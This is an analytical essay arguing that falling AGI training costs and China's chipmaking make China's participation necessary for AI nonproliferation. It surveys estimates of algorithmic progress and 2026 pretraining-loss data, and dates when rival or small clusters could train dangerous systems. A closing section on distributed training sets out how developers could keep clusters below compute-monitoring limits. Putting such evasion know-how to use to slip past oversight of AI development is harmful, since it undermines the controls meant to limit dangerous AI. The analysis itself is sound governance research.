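# Why falling AGI training costs make rival participation necessary for nonproliferation

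## The argument and its premises

AI nonproliferation is the effort to keep dangerous AI systems from spreading to more developers. The main worry is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Here the term also covers any other system dangerous enough that its spread should be stopped. For several years the United States has tried to slow China's AI developers by withholding advanced chips and the machines that make them. The argument is that this can work only for a while. The computing power needed to train a given system keeps falling, and China is learning to make its own chips. Once both trends have gone far enough, only the Chinese government can stop developers in China, so any lasting attempt to stop the spread of AGI needs China to take part.

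### Training compute and chips

Training adjusts a model to fit vast amounts of data. It consists of simple arithmetic steps called floating-point operations (FLOP), and the total number used to train a model is its training compute. According to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use*, training a recent frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes around 10²⁶ FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one operation a second, this would take about 400 million years. AI companies use hundreds of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), each capable of trillions of operations a second.

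The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), 246 million H100-hours, 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and $490 million. An H100-hour is one hour's work by an H100, a chip from the American designer Nvidia that serves as the common unit of AI computing power. These estimates rest on vague public statements by xAI and could be well off, but rough numbers are enough to show how much training time depends on the number of chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need a little over 100 days to do this much work, while 16 H100s would need about 1,750 years.

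Companies also use several times as much compute on experiments and failed approaches as on the final training run. Ostrovsky reports estimates that the final run accounts for less than a quarter of research spending on compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. A developer reproducing a known result can presumably skip many of the failed approaches.

An AI developer needs compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain why compute is the input that governments can control. Large training runs need thousands of chips in power-hungry data centers, which are hard to hide. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another. Very few companies can make the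 best chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the large majority of them, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. These stages of the supply chain are chokepoints, because a handful of suppliers can cut a buyer off. Algorithms lack these properties. Once somebody publishes a method, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

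Trained models are easy to copy, so a policy against their spread has to act before training is finished. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Nobody yet knows how one state could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

### Denial and a universal regime

Governments can use this hold on chips in two ways. Under denial, they withhold inputs from a rival to keep it from gaining a capability. Western states did this in the Cold War through CoCom, a committee that coordinated their export controls against the Communist bloc, including controls on semiconductors. Under a universal regime, states, including rivals, accept the same limits, and each enforces them at home. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way. After ratifying it, the United States passed a law in 1998 to bind its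 own companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites both precedents in the notes to its draft treaty.

Denial and a universal regime differ in who enforces them. Denial depends on the supplier's licensing offices and customs officers, and the rival government has a strong incentive to help its companies get around them. Under a universal regime, the rival's own regulators and police enforce the rules. A government can combine the two approaches. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues keeps export controls but aims them mainly at states that don't join.

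### The argument in five premises

1. The training compute needed for a given dangerous capability falls over time.
2. Denial can limit a rival's chips but cannot hold them at zero, and the rival's own production grows.
3. So at some date the rival's territory holds enough compute to train a system with that capability.
4. From then on, stopping builders there takes powers that only the state governing the territory has.
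5. Outsiders cannot replace those powers at an acceptable cost.

Conclusion: from that date, nobody can keep the capability from spreading to builders on the rival's territory unless the rival state participates.

None of the works discussed here makes the whole argument in this form. Its steps come from several authors, some of whom drew other conclusions from them.

**Falling compute.** Yudkowsky (2022) gave an early, blunt statement of the idea in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism. He wrote that people cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because "GPUs are everywhere" and researchers constantly improve and publish algorithms, so ever weaker actors, with an ever smaller share of the world's computing power, become able to build it. He guessed, without giving data, that two years after the leading actor gained the capability to destroy the world, five more would have it.

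Heim and Pilz report in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Such a fall comes partly from hardware, since a dollar buys more operations each year, and partly from algorithms that need fewer operations for the same result. The premise concerns only the algorithms, because a published method is available to everyone, including rivals who cannot buy better hardware. For language models, Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. That range is so wide that the timing of everything that follows depends on which estimate is right.

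The cost of training a model to a given level of ability is falling, even though the largest training runs keep growing. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the view of American chips as a permanent chokepoint is outdated, in part because smuggling is reportedly widespread. For 2024–25, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. According to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, this gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

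China also has its own chips. A Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia runs an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents on the company's Ascend chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. In theory, that site could supply the H100-hours used to train Grok 4 in about four months, ignoring any differences in networking or software. The largest known American site is much bigger, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 supply of usable high-bandwidth memory, a component AI chips need, is 73 times Huawei's. The premise holds despite these gaps because it requires only that the rival's stock be above zero and growing.

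**The crossing.** That enough compute will one day sit on the rival's territory is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a dangerous training run needs N times the compute that the rival can muster today. If the requirement falls by a factor *a* each year and the rival's stock grows by a factor *g*, the two meet after

t = ln N / ln(a × g) years.

If N = 1,000 and *a* = 3, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues use, the lines cross in just under four years if the rival's stock of chips doubles every year, and in a little over six if it never grows. Perfect export controls would therefore delay the crossing but not prevent it, as long as the rival keeps the chips it has. The one exception is if the required compute stops falling at a level above anything the rival could assemble. N is also unknown, because nobody can say in advance how much training makes a system dangerous.

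The draft treaty obliges each party to prevent dangerous development within its own borders, and its notes explain why. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centers down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. For smaller ones, they rely on domestic authorities, who can make owners report their chips, check distributors' sales records, interview the technicians who build data centers, and send in the police. Even if a satellite clearly shows a very large data center, a foreign government cannot order anyone to switch it off.

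The premise that outside pressure cannot substitute for a rival's participation has the least support in the sources. Barnett allows that diplomatic pressure, economic pressure or the threat of force might be enough to manage a few states that refuse to comply, and treats military action as an extreme case. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could suppress AI development elsewhere. Neither proposes using such measures against China, because both plans start from an agreement between Washington and Beijing. The premise is therefore best read as a claim about one large, nuclear-armed rival, and it may well be false for small states.

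The argument also assumes that somebody on the rival's territory will want to go ahead, which the list leaves unstated. Yudkowsky made this assumption explicit when he said that with more actors able to build a stronger system, one of them will. It seems the least doubtful of the premises, given how many companies now say they are trying to build AGI.

Yudkowsky, however, concluded that if weaker actors keep gaining the ability to build AGI, whoever gets it first must use it for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else. He thought joint restraint by powerful actors would only delay the problem unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, in effect took up that exception in its draft treaty of November 2025, which restricts AI research as well as chips. Barnett also works at MIRI, so the agreement among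 these three sources is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Heim and Pilz, who wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, also started from falling costs but recommended milder measures: buying time where it is rational, watching the leading companies closely and preparing defenses.

### What the conclusion claims

The argument concludes that rival participation is necessary, not that it would be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere would also fail, probably within a couple of years, when the next developer caught up. As the compute needed for training falls, even broader enforcement could eventually fail, because no government can inspect every home computer.

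Rival participation is also necessary only if the goal is nonproliferation, and only once training costs have fallen within rivals' reach. A government that gave up on stopping the spread of AGI and spent its money on defenses would not need anyone else to participate. Before costs fall that far, denial may be enough on its own. The five premises are consistent with using export controls to gain time.

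Participation means that the rival state uses its own powers against builders on its territory, with or without a treaty. A treaty is the most explicit form and the only one that normally brings inspectors. Governments can also cooperate tacitly, each restraining its builders for as long as the other appears to do the same, and checking by satellite, power data and supply-chain records. A government might also act alone, out of fear of what its own companies could unleash, or give in to pressure such as sanctions or visa bans. Beijing would be participating if it closed a data center because Washington had threatened to bomb it, but not if Washington actually bombed it, and a bombing that succeeded without intolerable consequences would count against the fifth premise. The looser forms are probably less durable. Barnett expects states to agree to prolonged restraint only when they are confident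 that their rivals are doing likewise, and a government acting alone or on a tacit understanding offers little proof of its restraint.

A rival state can both enforce a ban on AGI development and develop AGI itself. As an enforcer, it may be unable to find chips that companies and laboratories hide from it. If it has its own program in a military data center, it could stop that program with a single order, but it may not want to, and other countries may not believe that it has. Barnett warns that states may stockpile chips before a ban and keep inspectors out of sensitive sites. Participation has to cover both roles, because a government that shuts down its private laboratories while continuing its own program has only reduced the number of developers. From China's point of view, the same applies to the United States.

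### Where the objections apply

Anyone who thinks the best methods will stay secret, or will work only at enormous scale, denies that the compute followers need will fall as the first premise requires. People who expect Chinese chipmaking to stay far behind mostly dispute the timing. They can accept that China will eventually have enough compute to train AGI but argue that this will happen too late to matter.

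A critic can accept all five premises and still object that the leader will stay ahead. Heim and Pilz distinguish the access effect of falling costs, which lets more actors reach a given capability, from the performance effect, which lets each actor, including the richest, reach a higher one. The critic points to the performance effect and concludes that the laggards' systems will be manageable. He rejects the assumption, implicit in the words "dangerous capability", that a fixed level of ability stays dangerous after somebody else has moved well past it.

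People who would rely on sabotage, cyberattacks or military strikes reject the fifth premise, and perhaps part of the fourth. The objection that China will never agree does not contradict any of the five premises. If it is right, China's participation is still necessary, and nonproliferation is out of reach. Others object that China would cheat, or that falling costs would overwhelm its police too. These objections dispute whether China's participation would be sufficient, which is not part of the argument. They still matter, because knowing that participation is necessary would be of little use to policymakers if participation could never help.

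## Algorithmic progress and the compute needed for a given capability

Almost all the evidence supports the first premise, that the training compute needed for a given capability falls over time. How fast it falls is much less certain. In a 2026 survey for Epoch AI, Anson Ho found that the error bars on published estimates for language models range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The premise holds at any rate of decline, but the rate affects how soon the argument's conclusion applies.

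### What the estimates measure

Imagine a graph with training compute along the bottom, each step a tenfold increase, and capability up the side. With a fixed set of methods and data, capability rises with compute. Better methods or better data shift the curve to the left, so developers reach the same height with less compute. The size of the shift is the efficiency gain, and it puts hardware and methods on one scale:

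effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

With a fourfold efficiency gain, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP performs as well as a run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP did with the old methods. A developer who only wants to match what 10²⁵ FLOP previously achieved now needs 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. If that factor is *f*, the compute needed halves every 12 × ln 2 / ln *f* months. It halves about every seven and a half months when *f* is 3, and about every two months when *f* is 60.

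In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher distinguishes two quantities that are both called "algorithmic progress". Catch-up progress is the rate at which the compute needed to reproduce an already achieved capability falls. Frontier progress is the rate at which better methods raise the highest capability anyone has reached, for a given growth in compute. To measure frontier progress, researchers have to estimate what would have happened if somebody in 2012 had spent a modern budget on the methods of 2012. Because nobody did, they train small models with the old methods and extrapolate. Catch-up progress is easier to observe because it takes only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute.

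Denial depends on the pace of catch-up progress, because a state under export controls is usually trying to reproduce something a foreign company has already done. Its developers know it is possible, can read whatever the leader has published, and may be able to train on the leader's outputs. These advantages could make catching up faster than frontier progress. But frontier progress could also be the faster of the two, because if extra compute improves capabilities less and less at the frontier, leaders may depend on better methods even more than followers do.

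### How fast the requirement falls

The usual historical figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. The 95% interval, on updated data, was 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The paper covered only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The later stages, called post-training, teach a model to follow instructions, reason and use tools, and have since become a large source of improvement.

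Writing for Epoch AI, Ho acknowledges that the model in one of his own papers treated software as equally good at every laboratory on any given date, which is plainly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

Scher used a simpler method, based on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models released between 2023 and 2025 and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten common tests. For each of several score thresholds, he identified the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line to those models over time. The slope is the rate of catch-up progress at that threshold. The median across thresholds was a 16-fold fall in required compute per year. A weighted average, using weights Scher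 chose by judgment, was about 60-fold. The upper end of the range Barnett cites comes from these figures.

The individual slopes vary widely, from twofold a year at one threshold, where the line joins two models released about a month apart, to 30,000-fold a year at another. The steepest line starts with xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band about a week later, apparently with far less compute. That slope reflects how much compute xAI used rather than a week's improvement in methods. Ho gives a more extreme example, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. Over a year, that rate would be 5¹², or 244 million-fold.

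Still, a few unusual models don't account for the whole result. When Scher dropped Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, the weighted average fell from about 60 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. He also compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outscored Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute. If that pair were typical, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 40-fold a year.

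Some of the measured gain is probably not real, because developers increasingly train their models to do well on the tests that make up such an index, and test questions leak into training data. Newer models also reason at length before they answer, so they use more compute each time somebody runs them, which offsets part of the saving in training. Scher thinks this extra compute matters little for dangerous uses, because running a model costs little compared with what an attacker can spend. He cites a study in which a successful software exploit cost about $24.

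After weighing his own results against earlier work, Scher expected catch-up progress of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. Counting all training compute, Ho's best guess in the 2026 survey was 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He said his answer might change from day to day.

Prices offer a partial check on these estimates. In *The Price of Progress* (November 2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given test score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. After limiting the data to open models, to remove the effects of competition, and adjusting for cheaper hardware, they attributed a fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms. This figure is for the cost of running models, which can fall at a different rate from the cost of training them, so it is only weak evidence against the higher estimates,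 which is also how Scher read it.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall | Interval | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, models of 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 7.6 months |
| Scher, median of thresholds | Catch-up, models of 2023–2025 | 16× | none given | 3 months |
| Scher, weighted average | Same data | 60× | none given | 2 months |
| Scher, expectation for the next year | Judgment from all the evidence | 20× | 2× to 200× | 2.8 months |
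| Ho for Epoch AI (2026) | Judgment, all training compute | 10× | 2× to 50× | 3.6 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models | 3× | none given | 7.6 months |

These estimates share much of their data and some of their authors, so their agreement on "several times a year" is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. They also measure post-training poorly, because companies publish little about the compute they spend on it. But even at the low end of Ho's and Scher's intervals, the compute requirement would halve each year and fall 32-fold in five years, which would still support the first premise.

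In September 2026, the startup Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that it had matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading Chinese open model before post-training, with about a fiftieth of the compute. The run cost around $500,000 and used about half the pretraining compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. That would be roughly 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in a little over six months.

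Magic's factor of 50 is a gap between two developers in the same year, not a yearly rate. It means a follower can gain a great deal by adopting methods another developer already has, if it can find out what they are.

### Better data and distillation

If methods had improved tenfold a year, they would have become a million times better between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. Ho finds this hard to believe because DeepSeek-V3, though more efficient in design, is still recognizably the same kind of neural network as GPT-2. He thinks much of the improvement came from better training data.

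Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how far improvements in data and model design each reduced the compute needed for a given capability. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text, then trained small models on different combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold over the six years, while better model design cut it only 3.7-fold. These gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total reduction of about 44-fold, or a little under twofold a year.

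That is far below Ho's best guess of tenfold. The experiment used models that are tiny by current standards and left out post-training and synthetic data (text written by other models). Patel and Han also warn that careful filtering may help small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from messier text. They think advances in model design mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP cannot detect.

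Who can get the better data matters for nonproliferation. Everything Patel and Han used was public, so a rival could use it too. But the leading companies also spend billions of dollars on private data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. Unlike a published algorithm, a collection of expert-written problems can stay private for some time, though others can gain some of its benefits through the model trained on it.

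The capabilities of strong models spread to other developers mainly through distillation. A developer sends a large number of prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker or smaller model, the student, to reproduce its answers. If the developer has the teacher's weights, it can also record the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next word, which gives the student much more information than the chosen word alone. The student learns from clean, worked examples of exactly the tasks that matter, instead of having to extract the same skill from a mass of web pages.

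DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually include only the student's compute and leave out the teacher's. This understates the total compute the world used to produce the student, but it is the right measure of what a rival needs if it only has to train the student.

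However, distillation doesn't raise the highest capability that a given amount of compute can reach. If the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reproduce its result with less compute, but it won't make a student trained on the same 10²⁵ FLOP more capable. Followers who rely on distillation therefore depend on leaders to train more capable models first. A leader can also refuse to let its model be used as a teacher, by restricting access to it or keeping it internal.

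Measured rates of catch-up progress reflect conditions in which leading developers keep advancing and selling access to their models. If every leader stopped short of AGI, the first developer to continue in secret would have no model at that level to copy, and the compute it needed would probably fall more slowly than these estimates imply. Capabilities the leaders had already released would still take less and less compute to reproduce, because developers could train new models on the outputs of published ones.

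It is unclear how much of the measured rate would disappear without distilled models. Some studies tried to exclude them and still found very fast progress. Scher replies that such exclusions are unreliable because outsiders often cannot tell which models are distilled. Scher also sees no good reason to exclude distilled models when the question is how quickly others can catch up.

### Gains that grow with scale

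A better method can save a larger proportion of compute at larger scales, so it does not always shift the whole curve left by the same amount. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compares a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The paper extrapolates the gain to more than 20,000 times at 10²³ FLOP.

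Most of that gain came from two changes: the transformer and the "Chinchilla" rule, a better way to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. Other inventions of the period contributed little. On this account, some of the progress that seems to come from a steady flow of new ideas came from a few old ones, which helped more as companies spent more on training.

The figure of 20,000 is uncertain because it depends on extrapolating across more than six powers of ten. The experiments ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and those on LSTMs stopped below 10¹⁷. The gain also averages only 2.23-fold a year, well below Ho's tenfold. Ho notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than gains from scale.

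If the finding is right, it is mildly good news about small builders, because methods that help only in very large runs don't help anyone who can't afford one. Reinforcement learning for reasoning, for example, proved very valuable for models the size of GPT-4 but would probably have been wasted on a model the size of GPT-2. The compute requirement may therefore fall more slowly as it approaches what a small group can obtain, because fewer of the new methods work at that scale.

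But even a "small" cluster can now work at what was frontier scale in 2020. Sixteen H100s running for a year perform about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the point where Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at over 20,000. Scale protects less against a company with a rack of good chips than against a hobbyist with one graphics card, and hardly at all against a state with a data center like Huawei's in Inner Mongolia.

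If export controls stopped a rival's computing power from growing, better methods might help it less than they otherwise would. Davidson (2026) considers a similar case in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, to study how fast AI could improve itself on a fixed stock of chips. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the old methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods appear a little over three times as efficient. But if the company applies the new methods to only 10²⁵ FLOP, it gets what 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have given with the old ones, so at that scale they are only 2.5 times as efficient.

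Davidson thinks AI companies probably measure progress every few months, and concludes that the difference is then small because compute grows little between measurements. The same reasoning suggests that a rival with a frozen stock of chips would keep most, but not all, of the benefit of each year's new methods. These losses would add up if the freeze lasted long and the leaders' new methods came to depend on runs far larger than any the rival could attempt.

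### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist reported how well successive OpenAI models predict text before any post-training (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The measure is pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, this is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of one) that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction.

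OpenAI tested its models on some of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The loss was 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The typical probability given to the correct next token therefore rose from about 40% for GPT-4o to 48% for the unreleased model.

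Most of this improvement was recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The data don't establish that the cost of a given capability is now falling seven times as fast too. A model's loss depends on its effective compute, which is the efficiency gain multiplied by the training compute. A hundredfold increase in effective compute could therefore come from better methods, more training compute, or both. OpenAI's chart has dates on its horizontal axis, so it doesn't show which of these happened. Raschka said he would love to see the same chart with training compute on that axis instead.

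The sudden change may also have a more ordinary explanation. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used compute it had not yet exploited. This is consistent with Mowshowitz (2026), who observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. After such a long stall, a company can improve very quickly for a while by applying research it has already done.

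Anthropic's figures make this explanation more plausible. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to 机器之心, loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell to 0.225 for an internal model in November, or about 0.043 a year. The pace roughly doubled, while OpenAI's increased sevenfold. The companies test on different text, so their loss levels are not comparable, but OpenAI's much larger speedup suggests that something particular to OpenAI explains much of it.

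Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability because it leaves out what a model learns in post-training. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a broad index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. Progress on the index also didn't accelerate nearly as much in 2026 as the improvement in OpenAI's loss did.

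On the same day as Kaplan's post, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and in many cases much less. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, from July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The comparison doesn't give a yearly rate of algorithmic progress, because Anthropic and xAI may have differed in efficiency all along, but it is evidence against the idea that better models always need bigger training runs. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan also said a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run.

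backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since the clusters that nobody monitors may soon be large enough to matter. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, noted in reply that McCandlish had said "most" models. The strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

A rival cannot assume that its training costs would match Anthropic's. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors and had until now kept its training figures secret for competitive reasons. Followers benefit once they learn the leader's methods, work them out independently or distill the resulting models. Until then, they need more compute than the leader, and public information does not reliably show how long that delay lasts.

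## The period in which a rival's participation can work

A rival's participation can stop the spread of AGI only during a limited period, between two thresholds.

Threshold A is the date from which all the AI chips on the rival's territory, working together, could train the dangerous system. Threshold B is the date from which a single unmonitored cluster could train it. Before A, denial is enough, as long as the rival's developers can't rent the missing compute abroad or steal a finished model. Between A and B, the rival's participation is necessary and can work. After B, even a willing government can't find the builders by tracking chips, because so few chips are needed. In the extreme case Barnett describes, one consumer graphics card is enough to train the system, and governing AI through compute probably becomes infeasible.

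### Dating the two thresholds

Written with base-ten logarithms, the earlier formula for the crossing gives the time until either threshold:

years = log₁₀(compute needed / compute available) / (yearly growth in orders of magnitude)

If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, the gap closes by one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) a year. If it falls threefold, the gap closes by about 0.48 orders of magnitude a year. Growth in the available compute closes the gap faster.

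Every input in the following example is an assumption:

- With today's methods, the dangerous system would take 10²⁸ FLOP to train, or 20 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.
- For A, the rival has one million chips, each capable of 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and uses 35% of their capacity for 100 days. That gives about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.
- The rival's supply of chips doubles every year.
- For B, the unmonitored cluster has 16 H100s, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and uses 40% of their capacity for a year. That gives about 2 × 10²³ FLOP.
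- The cluster's hardware stays the same.
- The compute needed falls 3-fold, 10-fold or 60-fold a year, rates taken from the estimates in the previous section.

The rival's whole supply is therefore too small by a factor of about 4, and the small cluster by a factor of 50,000. If progress is tenfold a year, the first gap shrinks by 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, because the chip supply is also doubling, and A arrives in about half a year. The second gap is 4.7 orders of magnitude and shrinks by one order of magnitude a year, so B arrives in 4.7 years.

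The table gives the number of years from now until A and B if the system needs 10²⁸ FLOP of compute, and if it needs more or less.

| Compute needed today | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | A passed, B 7.8 | A passed, B 3.7 | A passed, B 2.1 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | A 0.8, B 9.8 | A 0.5, B 4.7 | A 0.3, B 2.6 |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | A 2.1, B 11.9 | A 1.2, B 5.7 | A 0.8, B 3.2 |
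| 10³⁰ FLOP | A 3.4, B 14.0 | A 2.0, B 6.7 | A 1.3, B 3.8 |

Faster progress makes a rival's participation necessary sooner and shortens the period in which it can work. In the 10²⁸ row, going from threefold to 60-fold progress makes A half a year earlier and B seven years earlier, so the time between them shrinks from about nine years to a little over two.

Nobody knows how much compute AGI needs, but this uncertainty mostly affects when the period starts and has less effect on how long it lasts. At threefold annual progress, a tenfold higher requirement delays A by 1.3 years and B by 2.1, so the period lengthens by less than a year. If the rival's stock of chips never grew, the period's length wouldn't depend on the initial requirement at all. It would be the time the requirement takes to fall by a factor of 12,000, the ratio between the compute the whole country can muster and what the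 small cluster can.

Freezing the rival's stock of chips would also gain little time in this example. At threefold progress, it would delay A from 0.8 to 1.3 years and would not delay B.

These dates are when a training run could start, so the finished system would come 100 days after A or a year after B. A is also an early estimate, because no government is likely to put every chip in the country into one run. If a builder could get only a tenth of those chips, A would come after 2.1 years at threefold progress. The assumed chip speed matters much less. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives a speed of about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for Huawei's Ascend 910C, and using that figure would delay A by only two months.

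### Distributed training

The example assumes that a hidden builder has one small cluster. In distributed training, many clusters in different places train a single model over the internet. A builder could keep each cluster below the size that authorities monitor.

Training normally needs extremely fast connections because the chips exchange updates at every step. A family of methods called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) avoids most of this traffic. Each cluster trains its own copy of the model for multiple steps on its own share of the data. The clusters then send each other compressed summaries of how their copies have changed, average them, and continue training from the result.

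Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, built a simulator to find out how far a well-funded developer could get this way. Each cluster has at most 16 H100-equivalents and an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits per second, thousands of times slower than the links inside a data center. The developer has about two years. The simulator starts with the calculations the chips perform and deducts several losses:

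- The copies drift apart between exchanges, which costs around 2–10% of the compute.
- Compressing the updates costs about 1%.
- Averaging many copies that have learned from different data is usually the largest loss. Depending on the number of copies and the size of the model, between 15% and 90% of the compute remains useful.
- In the largest runs, where two clusters share one copy of the model, compressing the data that passes between them costs more.

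Each cluster's small memory reduces the effective compute further. A developer with a large compute budget would normally train a large model, but a large model doesn't fit, so the developer has to train a smaller one on far more text than is efficient. The third column of the table shows how much compute a single data center would need to train an equally good model efficiently.

| Training compute, after distribution losses | Clusters | Equivalent well-spent compute | Hardware cost |
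|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (as for DeepSeek-V3) | 7 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $6.3 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (as for Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $441 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $3.8 billion |

Rahman concludes that developers could evade every existing or proposed compute threshold with hardware below every proposed monitoring limit. This holds for the calculations performed, but the largest runs look much less worrying in the third column. Going from 34 clusters to 4,706 costs about 124 times as much and yields only 3.3 times as much useful compute. Rahman considers the quality adjustment too harsh for modest amounts of extra text, since developers often want smaller models that are cheap to run, but the largest run uses 51 times the efficient amount of text.

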